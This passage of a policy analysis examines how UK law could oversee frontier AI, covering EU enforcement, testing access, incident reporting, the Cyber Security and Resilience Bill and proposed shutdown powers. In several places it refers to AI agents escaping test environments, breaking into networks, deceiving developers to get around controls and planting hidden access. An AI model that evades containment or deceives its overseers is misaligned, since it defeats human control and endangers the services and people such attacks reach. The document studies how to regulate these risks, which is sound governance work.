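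The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Euronews, summarised in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In late November, questions to the two companies were still the main enforcement news in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

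Europe's strongest power has been little tested, and it depends on a small staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and warns that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

### Access to models and independent checks

A British access duty would resemble Article 92 rather than the American state laws, which give officials no right to examine a model. In the Zero Energy test, AISI measured what models could do with their safeguards switched off, and usually only the developer of a closed model can arrange that. If the law required only "access", a developer might comply by providing an ordinary customer account. Testers also need enough time, and AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. An Act could set a minimum testing period and require the developer to supply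 a version without safeguards, along with technical help.

In the pre-release case, the testers have already seen enough to be worried. A right of access would stop the company from ending the tests after a bad early result and let officials check whether a promised fix had worked, but it would not determine what happens next.

Independent verification covers the company's claims as well as the model. For example, if a developer says its monitoring will catch dangerous use, an outside tester cannot judge that claim without seeing the monitoring. On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of a safeguard can help people get around it. A law could let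 a regulator read the full version while the public sees the redacted one.

Burnham told the same meeting that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, and might even work inside the labs. Experts working there would learn of a disputed launch much sooner than an annual auditor would, but they might also grow too close to the staff they were checking. California only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, so a company could comply by saying that it used none.

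### Training, internal use and release

Most product safety law applies once a company offers something for sale. That is too late to cover the AI-assisted development that AISI described in its November letter, or incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. This is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included internal deployment, training and containment among the gaps it identified.

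California already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. But Bot Mutiny reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. One difficulty is that the Act largely regulates models that a company places on the EU market, and a model running in an internal test may not count as one.

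A British law could avoid that argument by expressly covering training and internal use. In the pre-release case, ministers would then know about the model months earlier and could require the company to keep it in a secure environment during the dispute. Without such a provision, the company could agree to postpone the launch and still give the model to thousands of its own staff.

A duty to produce evidence before release would affect the test case most, and would be the hardest to draft. California and New York make developers publish information about a new model when they release it, but leave them to judge whether it is safe enough. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider gives the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The company in the test case would willingly write such a report, because it believes the testers are wrong.

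The duty would have to state how strong the evidence must be and who judges it. If Parliament demanded proof of safety, the most powerful models might never qualify, because according to AISI no such proof exists. If it demanded only "reasonable" evidence, the developer would argue that it had met the standard. A workable middle course might be to name particular dangerous actions, such as attacking hardened networks without human help, and require the developer to show either that the model cannot carry them out or that its safeguards have withstood a set amount of outside testing. This would give the regulator something specific to judge, though it could still judge wrongly.

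If the company planned to publish the weights, the decision would have to come before release, because even the European recall power would do little about copies already in circulation. Requiring stronger evidence for open-weight releases would therefore make sense, even for a model that would be acceptable if the company kept the weights and controlled access.

Even with all these duties in place, ministers could be unable to stop a launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment differs from the company's, and the same is true of a law that only requires disclosure. For that reason, the committee treated the lack of a power to stop a deployment as a separate gap.

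### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The summer's incidents show what a reporting duty could add. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In Britain, the chair of the science committee had to write to a minister in September to ask what reporting duties applied.

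A short deadline achieves little if the law defines an incident narrowly. California's list covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether California's duty applied.

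The reporting duty could include near misses, as it does in aviation. A developer would then have to report an agent that escaped its test environment even if it did no damage. Before a model's release, officials could use the record of earlier failures to check the company's assurances. The duty would also need to cover public bodies, since one of the summer's incidents happened during AISI's own testing. Models often misbehave in small ways, so too broad a definition would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports.

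Reporting also depends on the company noticing the problem and being honest about it, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers. British employment law already protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, if they follow its conditions. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may struggle to fit the concern into these categories when the danger is uncertain and no frontier AI duty exists to breach. California protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. A British Act could do the same and name an official recipient, so that an employee in the pre-release case could disclose an ignored test result without going to a newspaper.

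### Who would enforce the law?

AISI has the expertise to be the regulator, but giving it that role could damage its work, because developers who talk fairly openly to a research body that cannot fine them would be more guarded with an inspector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent protected and strengthened. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

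A separate regulator could set deadlines, receive reports and impose penalties, while AISI carried out tests on its behalf. Companies would know that a bad result might reach the regulator, so they would still be somewhat less open with AISI. But AISI's researchers could publish findings without also having to decide on penalties. A separate regulator would cost more and would compete with AISI and the developers for the same few experts.

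### The human rights committee's broader law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposes an Act that would cover far more than frontier developers. The committee of MPs and peers published it on 14 September and gave the government two months to respond. The report's examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. The committee found that AI developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although these organisations often have less power and know less about the risks.

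Its proposed Act would sort AI systems by risk. A shopping assistant would be lightly regulated, while a system posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps appropriate to their role to prevent harm. Organisations that used AI in ways that significantly affected people would have to tell them and explain its purpose. A new independent regulator could remove systems from the market, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

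The committee would also ban some practices, including subliminal manipulation and software that infers people's emotions. A passage quoted by Rijo would extend the ban to developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able "to evade effective human control". A public consultation would decide the exact list of bans.

Under prior approval, a developer could not release a system until it had persuaded a regulator, and any doubt would count against the developer. The business committee's access and reporting duties would inform ministers, but the company could still proceed unless someone had the power to stop it. The human rights committee's ban could apply earlier, during development, but its wording would be hard to apply. An agent that escapes a badly configured test environment has evaded human control in one sense, though officials might regain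 control within minutes. A court would need to know how capable a system must be, and how likely the harm must be, before building it is an offence.

The broader Act would help people whom a frontier law would not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by an ordinary screening program. It would also take longer to draft and involve many more companies. A government worried mainly about the next few frontier models could pass a narrow Act first and still legislate for the rest later.

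### Cost, delay, obsolescence and duplication

A frontier law would impose costs on developers and on the state, which would need scarce specialists to enforce it. A revenue threshold would spare start-ups most of the burden. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and cites OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. Those estimates indicate how much adoption could be worth, but they are not evidence that regulation would increase it, and a badly designed law could instead slow it.

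Delay is a more serious problem for cyber security, because defenders want the best models quickly so they can find and repair flaws. An open-ended review could leave British hospitals with older tools than their attackers. Parliament could limit the wait by giving the regulator a fixed period to finish its review, as it did for company takeovers, and by letting trusted defenders use the model during the tests. A review of a few weeks is short compared with the months a developer may spend on training, although it can feel long to a company whose rival has just released a model.

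Ministers have also worried that a law would soon be out of date. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan told the human rights committee that static regulation might not suit a technology that changes so quickly (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A training threshold, for example, could miss an equally capable model that a more efficient method had produced with less computing. Both parliamentary committees favour flexibility, and the human rights committee suggests putting broad principles in the Act and the details in codes of practice. Codes are easier to update, but Parliament would have less control over them, and the rules could change after developers had planned a product.

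The EU has also had trouble with timing. In May, Christoph described a proposal to delay its rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards might not be ready. The proposal left the powers over general-purpose models on schedule. This suggests that duties on a handful of large developers may be easier to bring into force than rules for thousands of organisations using AI in schools, offices and hospitals.

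Developers could fairly complain about filing similar reports in California, New York, the EU and Britain. Britain could accept the same documents and ask extra questions only where its law differed. Relying entirely on foreign laws would cost even less, but the confidential reports would go to foreign officials, and British ministers would have no right to see them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. That explanation would also reveal unnecessary overlaps.

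On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Six days earlier, Burnham had endorsed rapid incident reports and independent verification, but as the start of a conversation about global rules. The two positions are compatible if ministers want these duties only by international agreement. In October the government was already struggling to agree on how far its rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

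Reynolds's warning is plausible if Britain demands something that developers find expensive or think might expose their secrets, but less convincing if they only have to send Britain an incident report they must already write for California or the EU. Europe should eventually provide better evidence, since the Commission now has much stronger powers than any the British government has proposed. But according to Cornelißen, when journalists asked the Commission in September which model versions were available in the EU, it would not say.

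## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill let ministers do?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament in 2026, could give ministers some power over AI developers, although they wrote it mainly to address ordinary cyberattacks. Such attacks cost the economy an estimated £14.7 billion a year, according to Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Bill would expand the 2018 Regulations on the security of essential services. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025).

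The bill's original text tightened control over the organisations that attackers target, but put no specific duties on the companies whose AI models attackers use. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause on AI.

### Who the bill covers

The bill adds four groups to the organisations that the 2018 Regulations already cover:

| Who | Test | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Computing equipment that can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself | They house the machines that run models |
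| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms that run or support other organisations' IT | A break-in at one firm can open up all its customers |
| Large load controllers | Control of at least 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances, such as car chargers | An attacker could use them to unbalance the grid |
| Critical suppliers | A regulator designates them one by one | The likeliest way to reach an AI developer |

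The one-megawatt threshold for data centres is low, since fewer than ten racks of the latest AI servers can draw that much power. The bill's definition of a data centre service also covers landlords that supply only floor space, cooling and electricity. These landlords may fall outside the rules on national security notices.

Some peers thought electricity was the wrong measure. Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring a data centre of any size into the Bill's scope if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This would matter in the UK-hosted case, because an attacker needs only a few machines and could rent them from a small site.

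The bill covers managed service providers because they have deep access to their customers' systems, which makes them an attractive route for attackers, as the minister told peers at second reading on 14 July (Hansard).

A regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier only if the company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regime already covers, and depends on computer systems to do so. A failure of those systems must also be able to disrupt the customer's service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. The government's examples are suppliers of diagnostic tests to the NHS and of chemicals to water companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The firm adds that regulators would have to coordinate if several wanted to designate the same supplier.

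A critical supplier does not have to be large. Kanishka Narayan told MPs in February that size was only a rough proxy for risk and that these provisions could catch smaller providers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). Later regulations would set most of a critical supplier's duties.

### What organisations must report, and the fines

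An organisation that suffers a significant incident would have to send its regulator a first notification within 24 hours of learning about it and a full one within 72 hours, with copies of both to the NCSC. At present it has 72 hours to make its first report. Data centres, digital services and managed service providers would also have to warn affected customers as soon as reasonably practicable.

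Even a 24-hour reporting deadline could be too long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in AISI's Zero Energy test lasted 15.4 hours, so a hospital that took the full 24 hours to report an attack of that kind might do so after the attack had finished.

The bill defines an incident broadly, as an event that has, or is capable of having, an adverse effect on the security or operation of computer systems. Data centres would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact, which might include near misses. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing both definitions. Baroness Harding of Winscombe wanted to add a final report on the incident's probable cause, due a month after the full notification. A government change in August would require organisations deciding whether to report an incident to consider any compromised data relating to their service, not only data about its users.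 The theft of a power station's engineering plans could then be reportable.

For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, it would be £10 million or 2%. A cloud business with annual sales of £50 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, compared with a maximum of £17 million under the 2018 Regulations.

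Under these duties, the government would learn much more about attacks on British organisations, but little about what happens inside an AI company. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer would not have to report the escape unless the regime covered the developer for some other reason. If the escaped agent did no damage, perhaps nobody would have to report anything.

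### How a national security direction would work

The bill's strongest power lets a Secretary of State give a direction to any organisation that the regime covers. The minister must first identify a threat to the computer systems that these organisations depend on, though an attack need not have begun. The minister must also consider that the direction is necessary for national security, and what it requires must be proportionate to that aim.

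The minister would then normally consult the organisation, unless there was no time or consultation would endanger national security. When the government introduced the bill, it said a direction might require steps such as closer monitoring or the isolation of high-risk systems. A minister could, for instance, tell a water company to disconnect its pumping controls from the internet, or tell a hospital trust to install an urgent software fix by midnight. The minister could also give directions to regulators.

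A direction can stay secret if publicity would help an attacker. The maximum fine for disobeying one is £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same percentage applies to the directions used against Huawei.

| | National security notice, under the 2016 Act | National security direction, under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | UK telecommunications operators | Any organisation that the regime covers |
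| Who must approve it | The minister and a Judicial Commissioner | The minister |
| If the recipient refuses | The minister seeks an injunction | Fine of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover |
| What Parliament sees | General remarks in an annual report | A copy, without the sensitive parts |

Ministers would therefore gain a power that applies to far more organisations and does not need a judge's approval. A recipient could still ask for judicial review, but only after the minister has decided, and a hospital is unlikely to go to court during a cyber attack.

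Parliament's ability to check the secret parts is less clear. On 10 February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions even if ministers had redacted them, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, Spencer raised the exchange again in a point of order after the committee received a letter, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). The Intelligence and Security Committee would be an obvious choice to scrutinise redacted directions because its members can read classified material. If no committee has that role, Parliament might know that a direction exists but be unable to judge whether the minister needed it.

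### Orders to stop using a supplier

On 24 August 2026 the government published plans for a further power, which would let ministers order essential services to stop using technology from companies the ministers consider a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) describes the plan as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors.

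This resembles the power that ministers used against Huawei, but telecoms law covers only phone and internet networks. Under the new clause, ministers could also remove an AI model from hospitals, power companies and water companies. Earlier, at the Commons report stage on 16 June, MPs debated a separate new clause that would have made ministers review the risks from foreign state ownership within six months (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

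An order of this kind would protect hospitals from a model with a hidden flaw, or from a developer that a hostile state could pressure. It would not protect them from criminals using the same model, because it would apply only to the model's NHS customers. It could also weaken a hospital's defences if its security staff had been using the banned model to find and repair software flaws.

### How AI got into the bill

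PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, raised AI in written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill in February. The main attempt to change the text came in the Lords, where Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services. According to the House of Lords, they wanted to find out whether the definition already included generative AI models and agents. The answer would determine whether AI developers had to secure their systems and report incidents as cloud companies do.

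Other amendments would have given AISI a formal role. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital services that rely on AI to follow guidance from AISI as well as from the data protection regulator. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a new clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI, according to another House of Lords amendment list, which would have made AISI a regulator. MLex also mentions a proposal that regulated AI services should have to prove that they cannot carry out or support attacks on critical infrastructure, a test that the most capable models would probably fail.

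The Lords examined these proposals in Grand Committee, which sat on 1 and 3 September. By 2 September the minister had refused to bring AI developers into scope. Peers also failed to secure a power to shut down AI systems. But on 4 September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

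Three days later, Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents. Then, on 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the bill and the rules around it against AI risks, including loss of control. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. It also says the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control.

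None of this was yet a legal duty. The announcement said ministers would settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. But a week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment.

### What the new clause allows

The amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. The government also committed to share information abroad under the regime only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Officials therefore could not use the regime to discuss a flaw in a Chinese model with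 the Chinese government.

The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that did not comply, wherever they were based.

The two descriptions are compatible, because finding out why an agent broke into a company may require access to the developer's records and the model itself. But they give different impressions of how often ministers would act. A power to investigate after an incident would affect a developer occasionally, while a power to demand tests whenever ministers were worried would come close to the compulsory testing that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected on 6 December. His position fits the clause more easily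 if ministers intend to order tests only in particular cases and not before every release. The regulations would have to settle when ministers could order them.

Even the narrower version would be a real change from AISI's voluntary arrangements. After the summer's incidents, officials depended largely on what the developers chose to tell them. With a legal power to get information, they could demand the agent's logs, the instructions it received and the list of safeguards that were switched off.

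### How a foreign developer could become a critical supplier

This clause could reach a company in California through the critical supplier test. Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill's scope. The developer would not need an office in Britain because, according to Travers Smith, the regime applies to providers wherever they are established.

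The argument is fairly strong for closed models. Suppose a grid operator uses one to predict demand and schedule repairs. It sends requests to the developer's servers all day, so a failure there could disrupt its work. A regulator would have to show that the disruption could be serious enough to affect the economy or daily life, which would be harder if engineers could do the same work by hand or switch to another model within an hour. Many organisations reach models through a cloud company instead of the developer, but the developer may still qualify because the larger cloud companies are themselves regulated and it supplies them directly.

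Smith would extend the argument to open-weight models. This is much more doubtful under the bill's original test, because a hospital that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers may have no contract with the developer, and can keep using the model even if all the developer's machines fail. Ministers would need the new clause, or later regulations, to treat a faulty model as a risk in itself.

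The test also selects developers by how much essential services depend on them, which is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. It might cover the developer of a modest model that schedules ambulances but miss the developer of a powerful new model that no essential service uses. An unreleased model has no customers, so ministers could act before release only if the developer already qualified because of its earlier models and the clause allowed them to demand tests on a new one.

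Lord Ravensdale's amendment would have made it harder to designate suppliers. It would have stopped regulators from designating a supplier solely because it served one essential service, and required them to consider how many organisations depended on the supplier and how easily they could replace it. The largest AI developers might still have qualified, because the same few models serve many sectors.

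### The UK-hosted case

With the bill in force, the hospitals under attack would have to report the incident within a day, and the NCSC would receive a copy of the report. Ministers could then direct the hospitals to isolate their systems. Ministers would have a strong legal basis for doing so because the threat would be to the hospitals' own networks.

They would also want the data centre to disconnect the attackers. If the building meets the size threshold, the regime covers its owner, even if the owner supplies only space and electricity. It is less certain whether a direction could require the owner to act against a customer. The bill is mainly meant to protect the computer systems that regulated organisations depend on. The attackers' rented servers are not the data centre's own systems, and they threaten the hospitals rather than the building. Government lawyers would reply that the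 regime covers the hospitals too, and that protecting them is a matter of national security. This seems a better argument than any available to ministers under the electricity Acts. An explicit provision would still be safer, particularly because an owner that cut off the wrong customer might be sued for damages.

The bill's security duty does not clearly require a data centre to be able to isolate one customer's machines quickly, and existing law does not require it. The duty covers risks to the data centre's own service, which it could manage well without knowing what its customers run. Ministers could try to add the requirement through regulations under the bill. They would need to do so before an attack, because staff cannot follow a direction to isolate machines if they lack the tools.

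A phone call or a police seizure would usually be quicker than a direction, so the direction is most useful if the owner hesitates or the police have no crime to investigate.

### The foreign-hosted case

Only the developer can quickly close the attackers' accounts. If a regulator had already designated the developer as a critical supplier, ministers could demand information about the attack and require tests of its safeguards. They might also try to direct it to block the accounts, arguing that designation had brought it within the regime. If the developer were foreign, they would also need a way to make it comply.

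If no regulator had already designated the developer, ministers would be too late, because the regulator would have to explain its reasons and hear the company's reply before designating it, and the attack might last only hours. The bill might also not cover the companies under attack. It applies to essential services and their suppliers, but not to most shops or factories, so a retailer would have no duty to report an attack to a cyber security regulator.

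The new clause is likely to be most useful after an attack, when investigators want to know how the attackers got past the model's safeguards and whether the developer could have noticed sooner. Those answers could prevent a second attack. The clause is likely to be less useful during an attack, because a willing developer would probably have closed the attackers' accounts before any minister signed an order.

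### Too little scrutiny, too much discretion, or too weak?

Smith's main complaint is that the government tabled the clause for the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, so Monday 26 October was likely to be the only real opportunity to examine it in either House. The official timetable supports much of this. MPs finished their main work on the bill on 16 June. The Lords Constitution Committee reported on 1 July and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee on 21 July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Both reports came before the proposed power over suppliers and the AI clause. MPs also consider changes made in the Lords, but usually in a short debate.

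One defence of the timing is that much of the evidence for the clause came from the summer's incidents, and a new bill would have taken many months. The government could still have reduced the problem by publishing draft regulations with the clause, so that peers could see how it meant to use the power.

The objection about discretion is that the clause leaves too much to those regulations, which Parliament can normally approve or reject but cannot amend. Similar worries about the rest of the bill led Lord Clement-Jones, responding to the Delegated Powers Committee, to propose removing ministers' powers to change the Act itself by regulations. Removing them would improve scrutiny but make the law slower to change. Speed matters for AI, and a minister who wanted to cover a new kind of agent might have to wait for another Act.

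Developers might also respond to uncertain duties by releasing models later in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial reasons must explain its figure. The EU's higher figure suggests that stricter regulation might lead to more delayed or withheld releases, but Britain and the EU differ in many other ways.

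The Lords National Resilience Committee made the opposite criticism, that the bill was too weak. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026), published on 17 November, reports that the committee criticised the government's preparations before a survey in which MPs warned that the country was not ready for future threats. The bill leaves out the food sector, and Narayan had to write to MPs in July to explain why. As introduced, it also left out central government departments, so it would not have required the Department for Work and Pensions to report the attack it suffered in November.

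The criticisms about discretion and weakness can both be right. The AI clause could give ministers wide powers over a developer that supplies an energy company, but none over an equally dangerous developer that does not. Clear duties on all frontier developers would address both complaints better than more discretion, but they would amount to the frontier AI law that ministers have been unwilling to introduce.

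### When could ministers use these powers?

The bill had its second reading in the Commons on 6 January 2026 and finished its committee stage on 24 February. The government carried it over into the new session in May, and it passed to the Lords on 17 June. As of 24 October, it was about to begin its Lords report stage, where peers would consider the AI clause. A further vote was expected on 24 November.

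Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act. Even then, ministers would have to bring many of its provisions into force, write the duties for critical suppliers and consult industry on the AI regulations. Regulators would then need to decide which suppliers to designate, and a developer could challenge the decision.

National security directions depend less on this later work, because they can apply to hospitals and cloud companies that the 2018 Regulations already cover. If an attack came soon after Royal Assent, ministers could probably order a hospital trust to isolate its network well before they could order an AI developer to hand over its logs.

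## Should ministers be able to shut down an AI system or a data centre?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might let a minister order a data centre to disconnect a dangerous customer, but its wording is unclear. During 2026 some MPs and peers tried to clarify the law by adding a shutdown power (a "kill switch" in the press), which would allow someone to be legally ordered to switch off an AI system or a data centre. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed one in the Commons, and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in the Lords. The government rejected the idea on 11 September.

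### What would count as an emergency

Sobel's clause, NC12, would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves a shutdown power, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would not have given them the power directly, so a government that disliked the idea could have left the clause unused, as ministers had done by October with the AI clause in the Crime and Policing Act.

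If ministers did make the regulations, they could order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- There is a compromise of one or more of the computer networks that the bill protects.
- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
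- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The bill's definition of a compromise includes unauthorised access to a system and anything that enables it, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister might therefore be able to act on discovering that an AI agent had left itself a hidden way into the power grid's computers, even if the agent had not yet used it.

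"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard. A court could ask whether the evidence available at the time would have persuaded a sensible person, but the minister would not have to be right or to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. This test is stricter than the one for the bill's national security directions, which depends on what the minister "considers" necessary. However, those directions must be proportionate, and NC12 does not expressly require this. The minister also would not have to consult anyone or get a judge's approval first.

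### A gap in the definition

NC12 would let ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system "used or deployed" by one. It defines an AI system so broadly that a spam filter would qualify, so the catastrophic risk test is the main limit on the power. The clause also restricts "used or deployed" to systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to organisations that provide essential services.

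This is a serious flaw in the UK-hosted case. The group attacking the hospitals runs a private agent that nobody else uses. On a literal reading, the agent is not "used or deployed" by the data centre, so ministers could not order its shutdown. They could not close the building either, because the definition of an emergency depends on the same phrase. Government lawyers might reply that the AI system is the underlying model, which thousands of other people use. That argument could work for a popular open-weight model, but probably not for one that the group itself had trained or heavily altered.

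The amendment's supporters wanted it to cover such attacks. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the power would help if attackers misused British data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Miotti also said it would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text supports that use less clearly, because ministers could act only once a protected network had been compromised. NC12 mentions superintelligence only as a subject that ministers would have to cover in six-monthly reports to Parliament.

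### Equipment, drills and the High Court

The most useful part of NC12 may be the preparation it would require before an emergency. If ministers made regulations under the clause, they would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown, maintain a secure channel for receiving the order, and test both in regular exercises. The clause also provides for guidance to planning authorities, so a council could consider these requirements when a company applied to build a data centre.

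After a shutdown, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The order would have no expiry date. Before reopening, the data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one, so its other customers could be waiting for some time.

An operator that failed to prepare would commit an offence. Ministers could also give themselves, or someone they chose, the power to close premises and turn off systems if they reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to. This power is too broad. Read literally, it would let officials close a building because its owner had skipped a drill, even if there was no emergency.

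The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. The text requires written notice only of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly describes the operator as getting as much notice as possible. The right to go to court applies only when officials use these enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to get. The clause gives nothing to the operator's customers, although a hospital that lost its records system might have suffered more than the owner of the building.

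### The Lords version, and who supported each

Lord Clement-Jones's version, in the House of Lords amendment list of 26 August, closes part of the gap and extends the duties to AI companies.

| | Sobel's NC12 | Lord Clement-Jones's version |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers could shut down | Data centres, and AI systems that data centres make available to many people or to essential services | Data centres, and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale |
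| AI that could cause an emergency | Only systems available to many people or to essential services | Also any system operating from data centres |
| Who must prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers |
| Maximum penalty for not preparing | Left open | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Under the Lords version, a private AI agent attacking hospitals from a British data centre could create an emergency. But the agent would still not be a system "deployed on a substantial scale", so ministers would have express power to shut down only the whole data centre. They could argue that a power to close a building includes a power to close part of it. It would be better for the law to say so expressly, since ministers would nearly always want to shut down only part of a data centre.

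The duties on AI providers apply to anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, and the wording does not require an office or machines in Britain. On paper, an American developer with many British users would have to install shutdown equipment and take part in exercises. The new penalties also changed the numbering, so the provision on the right to go to the High Court now refers to the wrong subsection, a drafting error that Parliament's lawyers could quickly correct.

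The proposal has broad support across parties, but from a small number of people. Eleven MPs signed Sobel's amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and Chris Bloore, a Labour member of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, and the bill went to the Lords without it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative who ran TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, signed the Lords version. Its supporters called the power a "vital safety net", according to *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

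### Why the government said no

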